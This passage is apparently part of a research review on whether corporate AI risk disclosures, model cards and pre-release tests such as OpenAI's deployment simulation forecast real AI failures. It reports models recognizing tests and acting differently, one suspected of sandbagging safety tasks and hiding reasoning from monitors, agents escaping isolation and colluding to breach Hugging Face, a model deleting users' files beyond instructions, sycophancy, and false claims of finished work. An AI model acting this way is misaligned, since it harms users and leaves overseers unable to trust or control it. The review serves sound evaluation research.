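In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving 21 American companies from the AI Incident Database and looked for each one in the company's filings over the following 12 months.

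| Strongest disclosure found within a year | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit or investigation only | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

To count as general language, a passage needed to match only the technology or the harm. For example, a filing that discussed misinformation in general would count for an incident in which a chatbot gave a false answer. Only 84 of the 278 matched both. The researchers did not check whether companies had written the general language before the incident, so the 278 can't be treated as advance warnings.

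Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows led to financial losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content appeared in the filings, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

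Chincholikar and Chawla probably missed few disclosures. They read all the relevant filings for 40 randomly chosen incidents in the bottom two rows and found no incident that belonged in a higher row. The second row is less reliable, since a second coder disagreed with all three of its classifications. Like Allmendinger and colleagues, Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies almost never report an incident to investors, but the two studies are not fully independent because both use the AI Incident Database.

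### How specific are the warnings?

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings by American companies and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

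The researchers then read the statements of 50 companies closely, including the ten largest technology companies. The companies most often cited legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of complying with new laws or the danger of falling behind rivals. They often described harms to other people vaguely or as hypothetical, and the technology companies tended to attribute these harms to misuse by third parties. Other companies more readily admitted technical limits. For example, Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, acknowledged that neither its manager nor the companies it invests in could fully check the accuracy of the AI they use.

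*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), a British study, measured how much of the language in companies' AI disclosures was generic, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not do. Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to grade the disclosures in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. To earn the top grade, a company had to explain how a risk could arise and give concrete details, such as named systems, specific controls or measurable targets. A statement that AI is evolving rapidly and may affect the business got the lowest grade.

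In 2025, 41.2% of the British reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% received the top grade for those disclosures. The grading may be slightly unfair to some companies. Each report got the grade that most of its passages received, so one detailed warning among several vague ones would not have counted. The model found descriptions of actual harm from AI in only seven of the 9,821 reports.

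Generic warnings do not vary with a company's exposure, which is one sign of ritual. It is unclear whether companies that give specific warnings are better at predicting their own incidents. Researchers could find out by grading the American filings the same way and comparing the grades with Allmendinger and colleagues' matches.

### Risks in model cards

Model cards are closer to a review of an AI system than financial filings are. Developers publish them with a model to describe its uses and limits, although most are far shorter than a frontier developer's system card. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues downloaded all 461,181 cards available on Hugging Face in July 2024.

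Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks or limitations, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the standard template unfilled. In others, the developer only referred the reader to another card. Developers named a risk in just 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total. Many had copied their text from someone else's card. Copying may be reasonable when a model is a slightly modified version of an existing one, but it means nobody has described the risks of the modification.

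Rao and colleagues sorted the risks in the cards into broad categories. They did the same for 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and compared both with the risks that researchers had identified in the MIT repository.

| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
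| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrated on problems they could find by testing the model themselves, such as errors on long texts or biased output. These problems account for about half of recorded incidents. Developers said much less about malicious use, which depends on what other people do with the model. The relevant risks they did identify were sometimes described too vaguely to help. For example, one developer of a text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which suggests deepfakes but doesn't identify who might be deceived or how to protect them.

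Researchers gave more attention to malicious use, but also devoted 18% of their lists to economic and environmental harm, which made up only 4% of incidents. They were not necessarily wrong, because, as Rao and colleagues point out, such harms take longer to appear and news reports are less likely to cover them.

The comparison shows which subjects developers as a group neglect, but not whether any one card predicted what its model would do. The incidents also involve different systems from those the cards describe. Most models on Hugging Face work with language, while one recorded incident involved a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. Leaving physical injury off a translation model's card would not be an oversight.

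### Investors' risks and other people's

American filings exist to inform investors, so a company has to disclose a harm to the public only if it might also matter to shareholders. This probably explains much of the difference between technical failures and social harms. A driver injured by a faulty car can sue the manufacturer, but few people could sue over damage to the news media in general. Even when companies disclosed technical risks, they often mentioned no victim except themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found this in the relevant passages for 245 of 383 incidents involving AI safety failures and limitations.

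Fraud fits the same pattern. In 42% of fraud incidents, companies had never disclosed the type of risk involved. Many of these incidents involved criminals using a company's system to deceive other people. For example, when scammers run deepfake advertisements on Facebook, the victims bear most of the losses, and American law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post.

Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72, possibly because a single failure rarely affects the profits of such large companies. The study can't distinguish harms that cost a company nothing from harms whose costs it should have disclosed, so a missing disclosure is not evidence that a company broke the law.

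The law may also make it safer for companies to omit a risk than to describe it badly. Investors can't sue under the main American anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still take action. But a company that presents a risk as hypothetical after it has happened may be misleading investors. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges of this kind over the misuse of user data.

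Many AI developers don't appear in these studies. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it had no public filings to compare them with. The databases' reliance on news coverage also affects which incidents the researchers could match.

None of these documents is a full review against a risk framework. A company can write a risk section without testing a model, setting a threshold or deciding whether a release should go ahead. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, the main concern of frontier developers' frameworks, in their sample of 50 companies, which included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The low match rates are therefore weak evidence about how well a developer's tests would predict a model's behavior, but they are a reason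 not to treat a published list of risks as a forecast.

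## Can pre-release tests forecast how often a model misbehaves?

Pre-release tests can forecast how often common kinds of misbehavior will occur in ordinary chats, usually to within a factor of two, if developers run the tests on real conversations. But the forecasts in OpenAI's main trial were no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. There is much less evidence on failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, or on agents doing new kinds of work.

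### Why tests and real use differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in the real world. It cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. It also cites evidence that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may therefore comply when a user phrases one differently.

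*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a July 2026 paper by Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, gives three causes for the gap between test results and behavior in deployment. Tests cover too few of the ways people use a model. Their prompts are often unrepresentative, because testers choose ones likely to cause trouble. Models can also often recognize a test, which may change how they behave.

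Unrepresentative prompts have a large effect on the measured rate of misbehavior. OpenAI's standard tests use difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts in these tests, but only about 0.06% of its replies to users broke the harassment rules. The tests can also miss a problem entirely. None of the four models that Williams and colleagues studied produced extremist content in the tests, yet GPT-5.4 did so in roughly 5 of every 100,000 replies to users.

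As one remedy, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by how common such requests are. Suppose a model complies with 1% of requests for forbidden sexual content and 1% of requests for extremist propaganda. If 5% of conversations contain the sexual requests and 0.1% contain the extremist ones, the estimate is that the model will produce forbidden sexual content in 50 conversations per 100,000 and propaganda in 1. The estimate is accurate only if real requests are as hard to refuse as the ones in the test.

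### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues instead test the new model on conversations that users have already had with an older one. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
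3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. The researchers write grading instructions for each known kind of misbehavior and freeze them. Another model uses them to grade every reply, and the share it marks as misbehavior is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

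If the grader finds lies in 40 of 100,000 simulated replies and 60 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. Using the same grading instructions before and after release makes this comparison fair, but the grader can still be wrong. If it missed half of all lies both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered OpenAI's reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved content or advice that OpenAI considers harmful, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine involved deception, such as inventing the results of a search.

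The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. The main GPT-5.4 results use these later forecasts, so the test was blind, but OpenAI could not have used the forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

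### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. OpenAI had difficult-prompt tests for nine of the 20 behaviors. Over three launches, the real rate of one of these nine rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%), about as many as guessing would.

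Extremist content accounts for part of this difference. No model produced any in the difficult-prompt tests, so those tests predicted no change at each launch, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. This is a weakness of the tests, but it concerns only one behavior. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult-prompt tests in 7 of 10.

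Across all 20 behaviors and the three launches, predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Some behaviors are always much more common than others, so any forecast that put them in roughly the right order would correlate well with the results. GPT-5.4, for example, produced forbidden sexual content about 24 times as often as extremist content. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates.

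In a planned comparison, the researchers found no significant advantage for the simulation over simply assuming that every rate would stay the same. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average, and both methods were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. An earlier version of the analysis had favored the simulation because it mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

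The simulation estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). For the March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's rate per 100,000 replies | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
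| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The evidence for simulation comes from behaviors whose rates changed, such as lying about tools, which tripled almost exactly as predicted. The simulation came closer than the simple rule for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. The comparison on those 11 is somewhat unfair to the simple rule, which is bound to do badly on behaviors selected because they changed. A developer also doesn't know before release which behaviors will change.

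The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted that the behavior would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users. The errors that remained could not be due to differences in what people asked, so most of them probably came from the simulation itself. They suspect that the simulation ran the model differently from ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed. They estimate that with a perfect setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

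There has been little opportunity to check whether the fix worked. OpenAI published simulation-based estimates for GPT-5.5 before its release, but said in the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that it had since changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with the actual rates. It also reported that when the new simulation was used to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, it was typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. This is an easier test than forecasting the behavior of a new model, because GPT-5.5 was already in use.

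In the same system card, OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that harmful mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient standard for deciding which changes were real. If it tested 20 behaviors and none had changed, about two would still be counted as changes by chance.

Even an accurate forecast may soon go out of date. Rates of misbehavior typically varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

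### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real chats, simulated chats and traditional tests. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether each transcript came from a test. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real chats. The tests often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real chats that the copies misclassified were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

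Simulated chats were much harder to recognize as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real chats.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs of test awareness.

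| Sign of awareness in the model's reasoning | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| States that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how people oversee it ("metagaming") | 62–76% | 0.12% |

These figures may be too low, because models can recognize a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of this recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

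A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a forecast only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning.

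*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found a similar pattern but did not manipulate the models' awareness of being tested. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks might also look the most like tests. In one case, a model suspected a test and considered refusing to pour a liquid, but poured it anyway.

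Some test results are still useful even if the model recognizes the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an off-limits system 55.4% of the time in a set of very hard hacking tests. This shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can make such an attack and sometimes will, but not how often it would in normal use. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the system, but this result is harder to interpret because OpenAI found much more metagaming in this test than in simulated everyday work.

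Averaging the results of different tests can hide the effect of a model recognizing that it is being tested. Suppose half of a developer's tests are obvious and half are realistic. One model misbehaves in 5% of both kinds, while another misbehaves in 10% of the realistic tests and none of the obvious ones. Both average 5%, but users would encounter twice as much misbehavior from the second model.

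A test result can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting. If a user's strange request would also make the model suspect a test in real use, its behavior in the test is still a reasonable guide to how it would act there. But if the model becomes suspicious because the files around it look fake, the test may be misleading, since real files would not have that effect.

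### Failures too rare to find

Suppose researchers test *n* conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100,000 clean conversations, the upper bound is 3 failures per 100,000. If people had 100 million conversations a day with the model, as many as 3,000 of them could go wrong. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million clean conversations. These bounds hold only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound after 100,000 clean conversations is 6 per 100,000.

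Ruling out misbehavior that nobody has thought of yet takes even more data. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehavior. If, as they assumed, the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, the result rules out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. That limit is nearly seven times as high as 3/*n* would give.

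There is little evidence that the audit is that sensitive. In a retrospective check, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the conversations they studied.

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Many of the failures that developers' risk frameworks are meant to prevent are too rare to measure this way. A catastrophic failure that occurred once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. OpenAI therefore still relies on deliberate attacks and other targeted tests to look for such failures.

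In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a dangerous response. They found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added prompts. By extending the trend, they could forecast rare failures over as many as 1,000 times more queries than they had tested.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often rare failures occur by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt when that probability is around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500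 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one failure.

Outsiders usually can't alter a commercial model in this way. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that doesn't require access to a model's internal activity. The researchers used it to estimate how often 12 models, including two frontier ones, would consume extreme amounts of resources.

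All three methods still depend on the choice of prompts. Jones and colleagues' trend, for instance, can extend a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a million of the same kind, but it can't account for requests unlike any in the test.

### Can outsiders make their own forecasts?

Few people outside OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

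Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. In a companion post, OpenAI reported that the WildChat forecasts were weakest where current use differs most from the old conversations, especially for technical tasks and agents. It is also unclear how well WildChat would work for other companies' models, since all its conversations come from ChatGPT.

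Companies that build products on AI models can run similar checks with their own data. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations for a customer service agent that handles card deliveries. For each of the agent's four deployed versions, the researchers had 1,000 real test conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. The researchers use such simulations to screen proposed changes to the agent, but caution that the comparison does not show that the simulated company systems behave like the real ones.

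### Agents and new uses

Williams and colleagues' results for ChatGPT leave out much of what people do with OpenAI's models. The data excluded business accounts, coding agents, applications built by other companies, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. Misbehavior could be more or less common in any of these cases than in the conversations studied.

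The simulation also covered only one new reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, so the simulation could not show how a user would have responded to the new model. It could therefore miss a model that gradually strengthens a user's delusions while doing little harm in any single reply.

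Agents are harder to simulate because each action can affect the next. If an agent deletes a file, for example, the file must still be missing when the agent looks for it later. Letting an untested agent act on real systems could cause the harm researchers are trying to predict. For coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the responses of files and tools. At first, a judge model comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulation for real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, that share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

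The best evidence that pre-release simulations can forecast misbehavior comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. However, it published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders could not see the forecast before the result.

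The simulation predicted about half as many flags for serious misbehavior for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol (34 versus 73). Because these counts are small, a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 30% to 70%. But flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

Part of the improvement could come from Astra recognizing that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement.

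Reasoning that the monitor cannot interpret is a harder problem. The monitor relies on what models write as they think, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Williams has said he is very worried that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety tasks it dislikes. If Astra hides some of its misbehavior, the forecast and the rate measured after release could match even though both would be too low.

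Simulations of the physical world can also mislead if they pause while a model thinks. *RT-Safe* (2026) compared models controlling agents in a virtual environment that either paused while the models were thinking or kept moving. When it kept moving, the agents caused 6.4 collisions per trial, up from 3.3 when it paused. Other moving objects also ran into the agents about 34 times per trial while the models were thinking, which could not happen in the paused version. The safest model in the paused version was no longer the safest when the environment kept moving.

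Developers can make tests more realistic by running a model inside the software it will actually use instead of an imitation, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does. But neither this nor replaying old conversations can show what people will ask of a product that does not exist yet. OpenAI introduced dots, its always-on agents, 26 days after it released Astra. OpenAI's simulation had replayed staff coding tasks one turn at a time, so it gave little basis for forecasting how Astra would behave as an always-on agent.

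## What had reviews said before well-documented AI failures?

OpenAI had some warning before three of the four failures compared here, but it had published only one of those warnings. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt uneasy about a 2025 update that went on to make ChatGPT flatter its users. Staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The published warning said that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to go beyond its instructions, and the model later deleted some users' files. The fourth failure, a breach of an Australian government health portal, seems to have come without warning.

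All four cases involve OpenAI, as does the one model below that a review stopped. The comparison depends on post-mortems, which are accounts of what went wrong written after a failure, and OpenAI has published several detailed ones. Its prominence here doesn't mean that its models fail more often than other developers'.

| Case | Before | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good test scores and user ratings; some testers uneasy | The model flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions | User feedback and monitoring, within days |
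| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unclear whether any review covered the agent | An agent reached non-public government files | OpenAI found it about two months later |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Card for a related model reported no complete attacks on well-defended targets | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced it; OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later |
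| GPT-5.6 Sol deletions, July 2026 | Card reported that the model exceeded users' intentions more than GPT-5.5 did | The model deleted users' files and databases | Users complained publicly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | OpenAI withheld the model | Press report, which OpenAI confirmed |

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Its responses validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

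OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in the formal parts of its review. Its scores on standard test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

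Experienced staff also tried the model by hand. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had good numbers, and OpenAI launched it despite these few people's impressions. A week later, OpenAI said that decision was wrong.

The A/B test may have been misleading. People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy can improve the ratings that were supposed to reveal a bad update. Suppose that one update in five is sycophantic, and that users favor 80% of the sycophantic updates but only 60% of the others. A favorable test would then raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 20% to 25%. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, and it looked at the same kind of ratings in A/B tests, so the tests partly measured what the model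 had been trained to increase.

Customers had no published review of the update, and GPT-4o's original review covered a version no longer in use. OpenAI described its safety testing in system cards only for big launches, and it had made five major updates to the model since May 2024. It did not proactively announce this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

Only OpenAI has reported the testers' unease. The account is believable because it makes the company look worse, but it doesn't show how strongly the testers felt or how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

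### A published warning about GPT-5.6 Sol

The best evidence that reviews can forecast behavior in deployment comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. On June 26, 2026, about two weeks before the general release, OpenAI published a preview of the system card. OpenAI warned in its first main point that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended. The full card, published on July 9, repeated the warning and added that the rates were still low.

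OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) bases the warning on simulated coding tasks and on monitoring of staff already using the model. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that the user might have lost unsaved work. OpenAI recommended that people supervise the model, particularly during long coding tasks.

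Users soon reported similar losses. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a July 12 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes developers who lost files and entire databases. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, one of them, Shumer, acknowledged letting the coding agent run directly on his computer with full access.

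OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. In a July 16 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, said that most commonly the user had given the model full access and was running it without the usual protections. The model then mistakenly deleted the user's home directory, where people keep most of their files, while trying to set up a temporary folder. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called this extremely rare, said it should not happen even with the protections off, and began adding safeguards.

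The warning was right about the harm but only partly about its cause. In the card, OpenAI attributed the behavior to overeagerness and to the model treating anything users had not clearly prohibited as allowed. This explains the virtual machine case well, but deleting the home directories was more of a slip, since it did not help with any task.

The same card also reported a test closer to that kind of slip, which measured whether the model could finish a coding task without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, and OpenAI judged that it "remains strong" at this. For earlier models, OpenAI had added instructions urging caution, but it relied on training alone for GPT-5.6. It is unclear whether that change contributed to the deletions.

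The forecast also depended on the product. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had finished its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, so a customer who read only those results would have expected a more honest model. Programmers, however, had reason to expect a more troublesome one. When OpenAI's staff used the model for research, it updated a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

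Any long list of risks will match some later failure by luck, as many companies' filings do. This match is more impressive because OpenAI put the warning at the top of the card and described specific events. Those events had already happened inside the company, so the warning was partly a report of failures in real use, which may be why it was accurate. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statement that the rates were low because they do not know how many people used the model with full access.

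### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking problems, to find out what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. Risk reviews depend on this kind of testing. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into computers belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

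METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They expected the scorer to check whether they had reached the answer legitimately. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

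METR's report is the only detailed outside account of the agents' behavior, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to analyze the transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could redact private information. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR acknowledged that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the report's content and wording, but it stands by its conclusions.

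OpenAI published the full GPT-5.6 card on July 9, the day after the agents set up their main message board. In the card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. OpenAI based this conclusion partly on tests against two web browsers, in which Sol found flaws but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. Over the next four days, OpenAI's agents carried out an autonomous, end-to-end attack on Hugging Face.

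This doesn't prove the card was wrong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents behind most of the breach ran on a different model of similar scale, which OpenAI never intended to release and the card did not cover. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data to a public page. Hugging Face's systems may also have been easier to attack than the browsers. OpenAI had cautioned before the breach that no test threshold can capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

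The agents also worked together, which tests of one agent at a time cannot measure. METR found that they reached some milestones that none of them could have reached alone. A result for one agent can therefore badly understate what a large group could do. As an invented example, suppose an attack has three steps, and each agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working out each step. A single agent has a one in a billion chance of completing the attack. If 700 agents share everything they learn, they have about a 50% chance of working out any given step and about a 13% chance of completing all three.

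OpenAI also reported in the card that it had never seen GPT-5.6 Sol act as part of a broader misaligned plan. It based that statement on monitoring staff's use of the model to write code. It did not run its monitors on the hacking tests, where the breach was beginning, so the statement was no evidence about the model's behavior in those tests.

Safeguards explain much of the difference in behavior between the product and the laboratory. OpenAI ran the hacking tests without many of the protections it gives customers. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. A review of GPT-5.6 Sol as customers would use it could therefore have been accurate without revealing much about how OpenAI's models would behave in these tests.

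### Early signs that did not reach the right people

OpenAI's staff noticed some of this behavior weeks before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents gaining forbidden access to the internet. A June alert did not stop the evaluation either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

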